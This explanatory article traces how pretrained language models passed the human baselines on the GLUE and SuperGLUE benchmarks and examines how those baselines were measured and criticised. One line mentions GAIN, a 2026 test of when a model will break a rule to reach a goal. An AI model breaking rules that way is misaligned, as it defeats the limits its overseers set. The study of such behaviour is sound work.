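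Both accounts could be true, because a team can change both the question and the training data. Microsoft mentioned only the similarity method in its announcement, and Synced noted at the time that the company had revealed few details, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed to the score of 89.0.

The 90.4 per cent in the SuperGLUE paper must come from a later system than the one that passed the human score. The test is small, and the two systems differ by only two correct answers, 132 against 130.

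Microsoft's June system passed the human score because of a few dozen answers on WNLI. It answered 89.0 per cent of the questions correctly, which is 35 more correct answers than majority guessing gives. Because every task has equal weight, those 35 answers added about 2.7 points to its benchmark score. Without them it would have scored 84.9, below the human score. Its half-point lead over people equalled about seven WNLI questions.

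The gain on WNLI was not quite enough by itself to pass the human score. With that gain alone, the May version of MT-DNN would have scored about 86.5. Other improvements added the last point or so.

### What happened after the crossing

XLNet, another pretrained transformer, raised the top score to 88.4 within a month. Its main innovation was to predict the words of a text in many different orders. In some orders it predicts a word after seeing the words to its right, so it learns to use context from both sides without blanking out words as BERT does. By then the best models outscored people on four of the nine tasks.

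RoBERTa, which followed in August, is the clearest case of progress without a new design. Researchers at Facebook and the University of Washington kept BERT's network and changed how they trained it. According to Quanta Magazine, they used more text and longer passages, trained for longer, made the hidden-word task harder and dropped the next-passage task. That task turned out to have made BERT slightly worse. BERT's score of 80.5 in October 2018 was evidently well below what its design could achieve.

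It is difficult to say which change mattered most, since the leaderboard shows only the finished system. RoBERTa's lead lasted six weeks. Microsoft and the University of Maryland then made further adjustments to it and took first place, and by October ALBERT had passed them with what Bowman summarized as a more efficient use of parameters and a bigger model. (Parameters are the numbers that a network adjusts during training.)

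Late in 2019, Google's T5 reached 89.7. It was a much larger network, with 11 billion parameters, and had also trained on many labelled tasks. MT-DNN-SMART then scored 89.9 with 356 million parameters and a different fine-tuning procedure. According to *State-of-the-art Results on GLUE Benchmark*, it had the best result on five of the nine tasks.

MT-DNN-SMART's lead of 0.2 points over T5 is weak evidence that a better method can replace size, or that MT-DNN-SMART understands English better. It was 2.5 points ahead of T5 on QNLI and 2.8 points behind on RTE, so the order of the two systems depends on which tasks are in the average. GLUE was also close to saturation by then.

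T5 beat the human score by 2.6 points overall but scored slightly below people on five tasks: SST-2, STS-B, MNLI, RTE and WNLI. It trailed by at most 2.7 points on these, and its leads on other tasks were larger. Its largest lead was on QQP, the task of spotting duplicate questions, where T5 scored 82.5 and the crowdworkers 70.0.

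## How did models pass the human score on SuperGLUE?

Microsoft's DeBERTa scored 89.9 on SuperGLUE on December 29, 2020, a tenth of a point above the human score of 89.8. By January 6, 2021, two more entries had passed the human score: an ensemble of DeBERTa networks at 90.3 and a Google system called T5 + Meena at 90.2. He, Liu and colleagues (2020) give all three scores in a later revision of *DeBERTa* and describe their model as the first single model to pass the human score. Their table doesn't date Google's entry, so it is hard to tell how close the race was.

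Models passed the human score on SuperGLUE nearly 20 months after the SuperGLUE paper came out in May 2019, and between 16 and 17 months after the leaderboard opened in August 2019. The 14-month figure for GLUE is also counted from its paper, so the 20-month figure is the better comparison.

| Date | System | SuperGLUE score | Share of the 18.3-point gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | BERT++, the designers' baseline | 71.5 | 0% |
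| August to October 2019 | RoBERTa | 84.6 | 72% |
| October 2019 | T5 | 88.9 | 95% |
| December 29, 2020 | DeBERTa, single model | 89.9 | 101% |
| By January 6, 2021 | T5 + Meena | 90.2 | 102% |
| By January 6, 2021 | DeBERTa, ensemble | 90.3 | 103% |
| 2021 | ERNIE 3.0 | 90.6 | 104% |
| 2022 | ST-MoE-32B | 91.2 | 108% |
| October 2022 | Vega v2 | 91.3 | 108% |

The scores for ERNIE 3.0 and ST-MoE-32B come from CodeSOTA, a website that compiles benchmark results. They may be unreliable, because the same page lists BERT's SuperGLUE score as 80.5, which is its GLUE score.

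### Six months for the first 17 points, 14 months for the last one

RoBERTa, which closed nearly three-quarters of the gap, already existed when the leaderboard opened. Liu, Ott and colleagues had released it in July 2019, in *RoBERTa*, after finding that BERT improved a good deal with longer training on more text. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) compares T5 with the previous records as of October 24, 2019, when RoBERTa was still the best system.

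Using BERT++ as the starting point exaggerates the jump a little, because other researchers already had better results on most of the tasks. The best machine scores in the SuperGLUE paper's results table average 73.9. From there, RoBERTa closed 67 per cent of the gap to the human score and T5 closed 94 per cent. Including the paper's GLUE results on RTE and Winograd schemas raises the starting point to 77.5, which lowers RoBERTa's share to 58 per cent and T5's to 93 per cent. Either way, little of the gap was left by the end of October.

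At GLUE's average rate of progress, SuperGLUE's 18.3 points of headroom would have lasted about a year. T5 used up 17.4 of those points in less than six months, but models took another 14 months to pass the human score. Someone extending a straight line through the first two results would have expected this within weeks of T5's result.

Sources give T5's score as 88.9, 89.0 or 89.3. Raffel and colleagues report an average of 88.9, but the eight task scores printed beside it average 89.3 under SuperGLUE's scoring rule. The leaderboard also showed 89.3 in January 2021. The most likely explanation is that the team updated the task scores after a later submission and left the old average in place.

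### T5: every task as text

T5 (Text-to-Text Transfer Transformer) receives every task as text and writes its answer as text, so unlike BERT, it needs no separate classifier for each task. For the inference task MNLI, for example, the input could be the task's name followed by the premise "I hate pigeons" and the hypothesis "My feelings towards pigeons are filled with animosity". The correct output would be the word "entailment". The same network can translate or summarize if the input begins with a different instruction.

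T5's pretraining resembles BERT's. The training program removes 15 per cent of each passage in short runs averaging three tokens (words or parts of words), and the network learns to write out the removed text.

The text came from Common Crawl, a public archive that collects about 20 terabytes of web text a month, most of it menus, error messages and other text useless for learning English. Raffel and colleagues kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark. They dropped pages that had fewer than five sentences or contained a curly bracket, which usually indicates computer code. They also removed repeated passages and any page that a language detector rated less than 99 per cent likely to be English. About 750 gigabytes remained, enough to train on a trillion tokens without repeating any text.

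Raffel and colleagues trained T5 in five sizes with nearly the same recipe, which makes it possible to see what size alone contributed:

| Parameters | SuperGLUE | COPA | WiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 63.3 | 46.0 | 66.9 |
| 220 million | 76.2 | 71.2 | 68.3 |
| 770 million | 82.3 | 83.4 | 69.3 |
| 2.8 billion | 86.4 | 92.0 | 72.1 |
| 11 billion | 88.9 | 94.8 | 76.9 |

Each network is between 3.5 and 4 times as large as the one above it. The overall gains shrink from 12.9 points to 6.1, 4.1 and 2.5, but gains on individual tasks don't all follow this pattern. On COPA, where the system picks the likelier cause or effect, the smallest network did worse than guessing and the next one scored 25 points higher. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same sense in two contexts, the largest gain came last, so someone who had seen only the first three sizes might have concluded that larger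 networks would never help much.

The team also measured how much its other choices raised the score. A network with 220 million parameters and a modest amount of pretraining scored 71.4 on SuperGLUE's development sets, almost the same as BERT++'s score on the test sets. Training it on about 30 times as much text added 2.5 points, and design changes, such as removing runs of text instead of single tokens, added another 1.7, bringing the score to 75.6. Going from 220 million parameters to 11 billion then added 12.7 points on the test sets. Size therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the total gain of roughly 17 points.

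This accounting is rough because it mixes development and test scores, and because the design changes may help a large network more than a small one, as Raffel and colleagues suspected. They still called the increase to 11 billion parameters the most important ingredient of their best results, and wrote that "our goal is not to propose new methods".

T5 combined known methods at a scale nobody had tried before and closed 95 per cent of the gap to the human score. This counts against the designers' forecast that significant progress on SuperGLUE should require substantive innovations, unless T5's size or its borrowed pretraining methods count as innovations.

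### DeBERTa: separate vectors for words and positions

A transformer needs to know where each word stands, since attention on its own ignores word order. BERT adds a vector for the position to the vector for the word before the first layer, so everything after that works on a mixture of the two. DeBERTa keeps them apart. Each word $i$ has a content vector $H_i$, and a second vector $P_{i|j}$ describes where it stands relative to word $j$. Before scaling, the attention score between the two words is

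$$A_{i,j} = H_i \cdot H_j + H_i \cdot P_{j|i} + P_{i|j} \cdot H_j.$$

The first term compares the content of the two words, regardless of their positions. The second combines the content of word $i$ with the relative position of word $j$, and the third does the reverse. He and colleagues give the example of "deep" and "learning", which are much more closely connected when next to each other than when in different sentences. They left out a fourth term, which would compare positions with positions, because it added little.

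Relative positions don't always show a word's role in a sentence. In "a new store opened beside the new mall", both nouns directly follow "new", but only "store" is the subject. DeBERTa therefore adds each word's absolute position just before it predicts the hidden words, whereas BERT adds it at the start.

The third change was to fine-tuning, where the team adapted a method called virtual adversarial training. The training program slightly alters the vectors that represent the words, and the network learns to give the same output anyway. This should make it less sensitive to irrelevant details. Word vectors vary in size, especially in large networks, which can make the training unstable, so the team rescaled the vectors before altering them.

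Pengcheng He and colleagues tested the first two changes by removing them from a small DeBERTa. On RACE, a set of reading questions from school English exams, the full model scored 71.7. It scored 70.3 without the late use of absolute positions, and 69.3 or 69.6 when one of the two position terms was removed. RoBERTa, which the team retrained under the same conditions, scored 66.8. On MNLI, DeBERTa scored 86.3 and RoBERTa 84.9, and removing any one part of DeBERTa lowered its score by less than half a point. The design helped on both tasks, but more on RACE.

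Microsoft had already released smaller versions of DeBERTa in 2020, but the version that scored above the human baseline on SuperGLUE was a new one with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. It also had about twice as much pretraining text, a larger vocabulary, an extra layer for short word sequences, and adversarial fine-tuning, which the team had not yet studied separately. The team credited the result to the model's larger size, but they changed too many things at once for their results to confirm that.

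A comparison with T5 suggests that method mattered too. DeBERTa beat the largest T5 with about a seventh of its parameters. Half of T5 reads the input and the other half writes the output, and Raffel and colleagues estimate that such a network takes about as much computation to run as a reading-only network with half the parameters. By that estimate, DeBERTa should take roughly as much computation as the T5 with 2.8 billion parameters, which scored 86.4. DeBERTa scored 3.5 points higher than that T5, a larger gain than the 2.5 points that came from making T5 four times larger.

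Google had not explained how it built T5 + Meena, its best entry, when VentureBeat reported on the two systems in early January 2021, so the comparison cannot include that entry.

### GPT-3 took the test without fine-tuning

The top of the SuperGLUE leaderboard barely moved in the first half of 2020, but in May OpenAI reported a result for GPT-3, a network with 175 billion parameters, without fine-tuning it. For each test question, the researchers gave GPT-3 a text containing 32 solved examples of the task, followed by the new question, and had it continue the text. This method, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged, is called few-shot learning.

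*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that GPT-3 scored 71.8, far below both the human score and the 89.0 of the best fine-tuned system at the time. But GPT-3 matched the designers' launch baseline, which was fine-tuned on about 630,000 labelled examples. It needed fewer than eight examples per task to beat the 69.0 scored by a plain BERT fine-tuned on SuperGLUE's own 125,000 training examples.

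GPT-3's scores varied widely across tasks. On COPA it scored 92.0, second only to T5. On ReCoRD, where the system fills a blank in a news article, it came within about two points of T5. On WiC it scored 49.4, no better than chance, and the researchers could not find a wording of the question that helped. It also did poorly on RTE and CB, and the researchers suggested that it had trouble with tasks that compare two pieces of text.

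The gap between 71.8 and 89.0 mostly reflects the difference between few-shot prompting and fine-tuning. *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024) reports few-shot results for DeBERTa, the model that passed the human score after fine-tuning. With only a few examples in its input, DeBERTa scored slightly higher than a fine-tuned BERT but more than 20 points lower than it did with fine-tuning.

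SuperGLUE's designers expected progress to require innovation in several areas, including learning from few examples. GPT-3 was the clearest advance in that area, but it closed almost none of the gap to the human score. The systems that closed the gap used the full training sets.

### Which human scores fell

By January 2021, models had passed people on three of the eight tasks.

| Task | BERT++ | RoBERTa | T5 | DeBERTa, ensemble | Human | DeBERTa minus human |
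|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 79.0 | 87.1 | 91.2 | 90.4 | 89.0 | +1.4 |
| CB | 87.55 | 92.85 | 95.35 | 96.65 | 97.35 | −0.7 |
| COPA | 73.8 | 90.6 | 94.8 | 98.4 | 100.0 | −1.6 |
| MultiRC | 47.05 | 68.45 | 75.7 | 75.95 | 66.85 | +9.1 |
| ReCoRD | 71.65 | 90.3 | 93.75 | 94.3 | 91.5 | +2.8 |
| RTE | 79.0 | 88.2 | 92.5 | 93.2 | 93.6 | −0.4 |
| WiC | 69.5 | 69.9 | 76.9 | 77.5 | 80.0 | −2.5 |
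| WSC | 64.3 | 89.0 | 93.8 | 95.9 | 100.0 | −4.1 |
| Average | 71.5 | 84.6 | 89.3 | 90.3 | 89.8 | +0.5 |

DeBERTa outscored people on three SuperGLUE tasks, BoolQ, MultiRC and ReCoRD, all of which test question answering. Its 9.1-point lead on MultiRC put it ahead overall, because on the other seven tasks it averaged 92.3 and people averaged 93.1. RoBERTa had already passed people on MultiRC in 2019, when it was still five points behind overall. Raffel and colleagues were surprised by the size of T5's lead over people on MultiRC and ReCoRD, and thought the metrics might favour machine answers.

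The single DeBERTa model's lead was smaller still. Before rounding it was 0.09 points, which is what one correct answer on WSC is worth.

The gap at launch did not predict well where models would catch up with people first. Models started nearly 20 points below people on both MultiRC and ReCoRD. They started only about 10 points below on CB and WiC, yet people still led on both in January 2021. People had perfect scores on COPA and WSC, so models could at best tie. Raffel and colleagues saw the remaining weakness mainly in tasks with little training data. That fits CB, COPA and WSC, but it fits WiC less well because WiC has more training examples than MultiRC.

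The designers had expected the last 7.3 points on RTE to be difficult to close, but T5 closed 6.2 of them within about four months. The remaining 1.1 points did take much longer, and DeBERTa was still 0.4 short in January 2021. The first system to reach the human score was a later Microsoft model with 5.4 billion parameters, according to Microsoft's *Efficiently and effectively scaling up language model pretraining*. OpenCodePapers' *natural language inference on rte*, a list of published results, puts that model at 94.1 and Vega v2 at 96.

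The forecast about Winograd schemas was no more accurate. On WNLI, the GLUE version of the task, the best system had answered 132 of 146 questions correctly, and people had scored the equivalent of 140. T5 got 136 or 138, depending on the source. Some system must later have caught up with people, because Microsoft named MNLI and RTE as the last two GLUE tasks on which people had still been ahead.

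On SuperGLUE's version of WSC, the best score rose from about 94 correct answers out of 146 to 130 with RoBERTa, 137 with T5 and 140 with DeBERTa. Part of the gain came from training on an outside set of ambiguous-pronoun sentences, a method that was already public when SuperGLUE appeared. Kocijan and colleagues had recommended it for Winograd schemas, and Raffel and colleagues used it for T5. The designers' baseline was not trained on such data, so the 35.7-point gap they reported made the task look harder than it was. DeBERTa was still six answers short of the human score on WSC, although 140 correct answers would have matched the human score on WNLI.

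Models took longer to match people on WiC than on either task the designers had singled out. RoBERTa gained 13 points overall but only 0.4 on WiC. In January 2021 the best WiC score was 77.9, from T5 + Meena, still 2.1 points below the human score.

### Bowman's verdict and the last leaders

Bowman told VentureBeat in January 2021 that there was no reason to expect SuperGLUE to "detect further progress in natural language processing, at least beyond a small remaining margin". He said its tasks had been among the hardest freely available two years earlier. He credited the models' results to machine learning innovations, including self-supervised learning. If he was right, the designers had correctly judged what progress would require, although the T5 experiments suggest that much of the later gain came from making pretrained networks larger. No successor to SuperGLUE was coming in the near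 term.

The top score rose by only one point in the 21 months to October 2022, from 90.3 to 91.3. *ST-MoE* (Zoph, Bello and colleagues, 2022) describes ST-MoE-32B, which took the record with 269 billion parameters. It uses only some of them for each input, so it needs about as much computation as an ordinary network with 32 billion. *Toward Efficient Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation via Self-Evolution* (2022) reports that Vega v2, with 6 billion parameters, was at the top by October 2022 and had the best results on four of the eight tasks. It led ST-MoE-32B by 0.1 points, slightly more than one extra correct answer on the WSC task would add to the overall score.

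## How good was the human score that the models passed?

Both human scores were modest. GLUE's 87.1 came from crowdworkers who had seen 20 examples of each task, and the researchers who tested them called the result conservative. SuperGLUE's 89.8 combined the results of five separate studies, which used different methods and rates of pay. Models would have taken longer to match stricter versions of either score, but they had matched most of them by the end of 2022.

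### Twenty examples and a vote of five

For *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman hired workers through Hybrid, a platform similar to Amazon's Mechanical Turk. For each task, a worker read short instructions and answered 20 practice questions from the development set, five to a page, with a button that revealed the correct labels. Workers had to get at least 65 per cent right to continue, but this was a weak filter because they could press the button and then change their answers. Practice paid about $7.60 an hour and the main task about $17.

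Five workers then labelled each of 500 randomly chosen test questions per task, or 145 for WNLI. The majority answer counted as the human answer, except on STS-B, where the answer is a number and the researchers averaged the five ratings. On MNLI, where workers chose among three labels, about 2 per cent of the votes ended in a tie, and the researchers took whichever tied label was more common in the development set.

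The short training probably lowered the human score, but the voting raised it. A majority vote of five people is usually more accurate than the average voter, so 87.1 is a group's score, not an individual's. Results on Winograd schemas give some idea of the difference. In a 2015 study by David Bender, crowdworkers averaged 92.1 per cent on the original public schemas. GLUE's workers scored 95.9 per cent by majority vote in groups of five, though on a different set of schemas.

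On CoLA, the task about acceptable sentences, the workers read that someone had spoken the sentence and judged whether the speaker was a native speaker of English. The linguists who supplied the labels had answered a slightly different question. The workers scored 66.4. Warstadt and colleagues had earlier given 200 of the sentences to linguistics PhD students, and the majority vote of five students scored 71.3.

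That difference of 4.9 points on one task changes the GLUE average by about half a point. With the students' result in place of the crowdworkers', the human score would have been 87.6 instead of 87.1. Microsoft's MT-DNN, the first system to pass 87.1, scored 87.6, so it would only have tied the human score. XLNet would still have passed 87.6 a month later.

### Tasks whose rules the workers had to guess

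BERT already scored higher than the crowdworkers on three tasks. Two of them, QQP and MRPC, involve judging whether two texts mean the same thing, and the third, QNLI, involves judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. BERT's lead was largest on QQP, where its accuracy was 89.3 per cent and the crowdworkers' was 80.4 per cent.

QQP's labels are hard to predict from a short explanation. "How do you know if you're in love?" counts as the same question as one that adds "or just attracted to someone", but a question about how long a power bank takes to charge counts as different from the same question about a somewhat larger power bank. Nangia and Bowman had no access to the dataset's guidelines and could not write concise instructions that matched its labels. Their workers had to work out the rule from 20 examples, while BERT had 364,000.

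BERT's scores with less training data support this explanation. When it was limited to 1,000 examples per task, it fell behind the crowdworkers on all nine tasks, including the three where it had led. With 500, its GLUE score was 68.5, which was 18.6 points below that of the crowdworkers, who had seen 20 examples. The comparison was still unequal, because the workers also had written instructions and a lifetime of English, which BERT lacked. But the result shows that BERT owed its leads to large training sets, and that people learned the tasks from far fewer examples.

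Nangia and Bowman also looked at the questions on which all five workers agreed. This subset leaves out questions that the instructions did not settle and questions that were difficult even for someone who understood the task. BERT learns the labelling rules from its training data, so only the removal of difficult questions should help it. The researchers therefore had BERT's answers scored on the same subset. The table shows the four tasks with the largest shifts and the average over all nine tasks.

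| Task | People, all questions | People, unanimous questions | BERT, all questions | BERT, unanimous questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 66.4 | 83.6 | 60.5 | 69.2 |
| MRPC | 83.6 | 91.9 | 87.4 | 90.8 |
| QQP | 70.0 | 81.8 | 80.7 | 85.3 |
| WNLI | 95.9 | 97.5 | 65.1 | 59.3 |
| GLUE average | 87.1 | 93.7 | 80.5 | 83.5 |

People gained 6.6 points and BERT gained 3.0. By Nangia and Bowman's reasoning, BERT's gain roughly measures the effect of easier questions, so the other 3.6 points of the human gain come from removing questions that the instructions left unclear.

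This probably overstates the effect of the instructions. When people disagree on a question, their majority answer is more likely to be wrong, so selecting questions on which people agree raises the human score almost automatically. Selecting questions on which five separately trained copies of BERT agreed would raise BERT's score in the same way.

Even when all five workers agreed on a QQP pair, their answer differed from the official label about one time in ten. Either they misunderstood the rule in the same way or the label was wrong, and the scores alone don't show which.

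### How SuperGLUE's 89.8 came together

Wang and colleagues took four of SuperGLUE's eight human scores from earlier papers and measured the other four by hiring crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) traced how many questions people had answered for each task and how much they were paid.

| Task | Who tested people | Test questions people answered | Pay per hour | Human task score |
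|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | SuperGLUE's designers | 100 of 3,245 | $23.75 | 89.0 |
| CB | SuperGLUE's designers | 100 of 250 | $23.75 | 97.35 |
| COPA | SuperGLUE's designers | 100 of 500 | $23.75 | 100.0 |
| WSC | SuperGLUE's designers | all 146 | $23.75 | 100.0 |
| RTE | Nangia and Bowman, for GLUE | 500 of 3,000 | $17 | 93.6 |
| WiC | the dataset's creators | 300 of 1,400 | not given | 80.0 |
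| MultiRC | the dataset's creators | accounts differ | not given | 66.85 |
| ReCoRD | the dataset's creators | all 10,000 | $3.60 | 91.5 |

SuperGLUE used a stricter version of the GLUE method for its own four tasks. Workers practised on up to 30 examples, and only those who scored at or above the median could go on to the test. The human scores on these tasks therefore reflect the better half of the workers, who voted in groups of five, as in GLUE.

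The selection of CB items also favoured people, because the benchmark includes only items on which the original annotators had agreed more than 80 per cent of the time. Much as in GLUE's unanimous subset, this removes many items that a human majority might get wrong. For WiC, which asks whether a word has the same sense in two contexts, the human score of 80.0 is an average of individual scores between 79 and 82 rather than the result of a majority vote, which might well have been higher.

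The MultiRC figure is the most doubtful of the eight. According to a note in the SuperGLUE paper, it comes from a subset of the test set that the leaderboard used to score models. Declerck and colleagues instead report that four native speakers answered the whole test set. The note is probably more reliable, since SuperGLUE's designers assembled the benchmark's version of the data.

*Looking Beyond the Surface* (Khashabi and Chaturvedi, 2018), which introduced MultiRC, reports a human F1 of 88.1 on a subset of the data, while SuperGLUE uses 81.8. The two figures may come from different questions or different ways of computing F1. If SuperGLUE used 88.1 instead, its overall human score would rise by 0.4 points to 90.2, and the single DeBERTa model that scored 89.9 would not have passed it.

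Small samples also make the human scores uncertain. People answered 89 of 100 BoolQ questions correctly, which is compatible with a true accuracy of about 83 to 95 per cent. That uncertainty alone could move SuperGLUE's overall human score by nearly 0.8 points in either direction, which is more than DeBERTa's first lead of 0.1 points.

### The critique by Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues

Declerck and colleagues reviewed these methods in 2023, when the human score had dropped to eighth place on SuperGLUE's leaderboard and 23rd on GLUE's. They argue that comparisons of models with people on SuperGLUE and the reading test SQuAD are unfair to people, and that claims of superhuman performance lack a sound basis.

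Their most prominent complaint is that people and models answered different test questions, since on most tasks people saw only a sample. A random sample makes the human score less precise but does not systematically lower it, so the small samples may have raised human scores as easily as lowered them. The complaint is more serious for MultiRC, where the smaller set was whichever part of the test set was available, not a random sample.

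They also suspect that low pay produced careless answers. Models first overtook people on ReCoRD, MultiRC and BoolQ. ReCoRD's 2,257 workers earned about $3.60 an hour, which fits the suspicion, but BoolQ's workers earned $23.75, and MultiRC's pay is unknown. Nobody varied the pay and measured the effect, so low pay is a plausible explanation without much evidence.

The label errors are easier to verify. One BoolQ passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the label for "is it bad to wash your hair with shower gel" is "true". A MultiRC question asks how old the art collector Cornelius Gurlitt was when he died. "At the age of 81" and "80 years old" are labeled correct, but "81" is labeled incorrect. A careful reader loses marks on such items, but a model may lose fewer if the errors follow a pattern it can learn from the training set.

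Some of the supposed errors are disputable. In a CB item a speaker says "I don't think they've ever made a movie, do you?", and the dataset labels as false the statement that they have made one. Declerck and colleagues object that doubting something does not make it untrue. But SuperGLUE's instructions asked workers how certain the speaker was rather than what was true, which makes the label defensible. The workers seem to have understood this, since they scored 97.35 on the task.

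Declerck and colleagues give examples of errors but no error rate. SuperGLUE's test labels are private, so the examples presumably come from the public parts of the datasets, and it is hard to know how many points people lost on the test because of such errors.

At a language-technology conference in Copenhagen in 2022, they gave six WiC items to 25 participants, and the majority contradicted the official label on three. One item pairs a depressing "picture" of life in Poland with a man who had no clear "picture" of himself. The dataset treats these as different senses, but 18 of the 25 participants considered them the same. Six items cannot represent the whole task, especially as three of them also appear in the paper's list of problem cases. But the participants were presumably more used to such questions than the average crowdworker, and they could not reliably recover the labels either.

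Poor labels can also limit models' scores, as WiC shows. Its human score of 80.0 was the second lowest in SuperGLUE, yet the five leading systems in the 2023 review all scored below it, between 77.1 and 77.7. Models can easily beat a low human score only if they can learn something about the labels that people cannot.

The critique does not show that people were still better. Declerck and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that without a fair test they "cannot even claim the opposite".

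### The case for a modest bar

In May 2019 Nangia and Bowman wanted to know whether GLUE had headroom left. A low estimate of human ability was safe for that purpose, because if briefly trained workers beat the best system, better-prepared people would too. But a system that outscores those workers may still trail people who know the task well, so a claim of superhuman performance requires comparing the system with those people.

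Nangia and Bowman measured human performance in the same way on all nine GLUE tasks, which made it possible to see where people were furthest ahead of machines. Researchers had previously reported human performance or agreement for some of the tasks, but they had measured it in different ways. For RTE, agreement between annotators ranged from 80 per cent on the first release of the data to 97 per cent on the fifth. Consistency is a weaker defence of SuperGLUE's human scores, because only five of the eight come from the same kind of procedure.

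We can check whether the modest human scores matter to the history of the two benchmarks by raising those scores. The adjusted scores in this table are calculated from the published results.

| Human score | Value | Reached by |
|---|---|---|
| GLUE, as published | 87.1 | MT-DNN, June 2019 |
| GLUE, with linguistics students on CoLA | 87.6 | MT-DNN, June 2019 (level) |
| GLUE, unanimous questions, less BERT's gain | 90.7 | DeBERTa, by May 2021 |
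| GLUE, unanimous questions | 93.7 | no system by January 2022 |
| SuperGLUE, as published | 89.8 | DeBERTa, December 2020 |
| SuperGLUE, with the higher MultiRC F1 | 90.2 | DeBERTa ensemble, by January 2021 |
| SuperGLUE, without MultiRC | 92.9 | Vega v2, by October 2022 |

The best score on the GLUE leaderboard on January 1, 2022 was 91.3, from a model called Vega v1, according to *Bag of Tricks for Effective Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2023). It is uncertain whether a later entry reached 93.7. But 93.7 is the wrong target for a leaderboard score, because people achieved it on an easier subset of the questions and the leaderboard uses all of them.

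Subtracting the 3.0 points that BERT gained on the subset gives a fairer human score of about 90.7 for the full test. DeBERTa had 90.8 by May 2021, so models would have passed this score within 37 months of GLUE's publication, compared with 14 months for the actual human score. A stronger system has less room than BERT had to gain on easy questions, so the right deduction may be smaller and the fairer score somewhat higher.

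A higher human score on MultiRC would have delayed models from passing the overall human score on SuperGLUE by eight days at most. Leaving MultiRC out makes more difference. On average across the other seven tasks, people were still ahead of the DeBERTa ensemble in January 2021, but by October 2022 Vega v2 had passed them, 93.6 to 92.9. These averages use the first metric for tasks that have two. This is a harsh test of the models, since it drops the task on which they did best against people.

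*How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (Shavrina and Malykh, 2021) recalculated the GLUE and SuperGLUE leaderboards with the geometric and harmonic means, which penalise a low score on any one task more than the ordinary average does. People came first on both, but their lead on SuperGLUE came from the paper's inclusion of two diagnostic sets that do not count towards the benchmark score. People led DeBERTa by about ten points on one of these sets. Over the eight scored tasks alone, DeBERTa leads by 89.9 to 89.1 on the geometric mean and by a little more on the harmonic mean.

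### Human scores since 2025

Many of the same weaknesses recur in newer tests. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) cites a 2025 review of human baselines that found samples that were small or chosen for convenience, different questions for people and models, and no statement of uncertainty. The paper proposes replacing the single human score with a distribution, so that a model's result would correspond to the share of the population that does as well on questions of a given difficulty. GLUE's 87.1 does not show how much individual workers differed, so it cannot be read this way.

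Some recent tests correct particular faults:

- *GAIN* (2026), which tests when a model will break a rule to reach a goal, gave people the same instructions as the models. Seven crowdworkers judged each of its 1,200 scenarios, and dummy scenarios caught those who were not paying attention.
- *RAIL* (2026), a test of how well models understand sound, scored people and models on the same 640 questions. Its 24 participants answered 100 questions each, which comes to fewer than four answers per question.
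- *AwarenessBench* (2026) reports on three groups of 12 people: high-school students, PhD students and engineers. Its rules forbid search engines and chatbots, a precaution that GLUE's designers hardly needed in 2019.

Other recent baselines are weaker than GLUE's. The one in *Toward Cognitive Supersensing in Multimodal Large Language Model* (2026) comes from 20 unpaid volunteers, aged 18 to 34, who answered 100 questions, though the paper does not present their result as an estimate for the population. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, recommends that developers state how many people took the test, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and how their conditions differed from the model's.

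Better recruitment does not fix labels that people reject. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) found that people's answers matched the official ones only 69.7 per cent of the time, on average, across nine AI tests. For tests of how human-like a model is, it recommends using people's own responses as the correct answers. That would suit a task like QQP, where the right answer depends on how people understand a question. A higher score would then mean a closer resemblance to people, though, so a model could match the human score but not meaningfully surpass it.

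## Did passing the tests show that the models understood language?

Passing the human score showed that a pretrained network, after fine-tuning, could answer the test questions about as accurately as briefly trained crowdworkers. It did not show how the network found its answers. In 2018 and 2019, several groups found that systems with high scores on inference tasks relied on shortcuts, surface patterns that predict the right answer without requiring the ability being tested. Bowman replied that shortcuts explained only part of the scores, and later said that researchers kept citing old systems' failures as evidence against better ones.

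### Guessing the label from half the question

To create MNLI, crowdworkers read a premise and wrote three hypotheses: one that had to be true, one that might be true and one that had to be false. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) tested whether the workers' writing habits revealed the labels. They trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only which words and word pairs occurred. On MNLI, it labelled 53.9 per cent of examples correctly in the genres it was trained on and 52.3 per cent in new ones, compared with about 35 per cent for always choosing the most common label. On SNLI, Bowman's older inference dataset, it got 67.0 per cent.

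Workers who had to write a false hypothesis often just added a negation, so "nobody", "never" and "nothing" became signs of contradiction. When the hypothesis only might be true, they tended to invent a reason or purpose, and when it had to be true, they replaced a specific word with a general one. The SNLI instructions may have encouraged this. Their sample premise was "Two dogs are running through a field" and the true hypothesis was "There are animals outdoors". Both "animal" and "outdoors" were among the strongest signs of entailment in the data.

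Gururangan and colleagues then split the test questions by whether the classifier had answered them correctly. On MNLI's familiar genres, the best of three inference systems scored 87.6% on the questions the classifier got right and 64.1% on those it got wrong. They concluded that the field had overestimated its success. The split may overstate the problem, because questions without a helpful cue could also be harder for other reasons. The system also correctly answered nearly two-thirds of the questions that the classifier got wrong by guessing from the hypothesis.

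All three of those systems predate BERT, which scored 86.3 on MNLI, 51 points more than always giving the most common label. The hypothesis-only classifier beat that baseline by about 18 points. BERT must have gained the rest by using the premise, though a model can also use shortcuts when comparing two sentences.

GLUE's designers knew about the cues because two of them, Bowman and Levy, had worked on the study, which came out a month before GLUE. The designers kept MNLI in the suite but checked the diagnostic set by the same method, and hypothesis-only classifiers did no better than chance on it (32.7 and 36.4 per cent).

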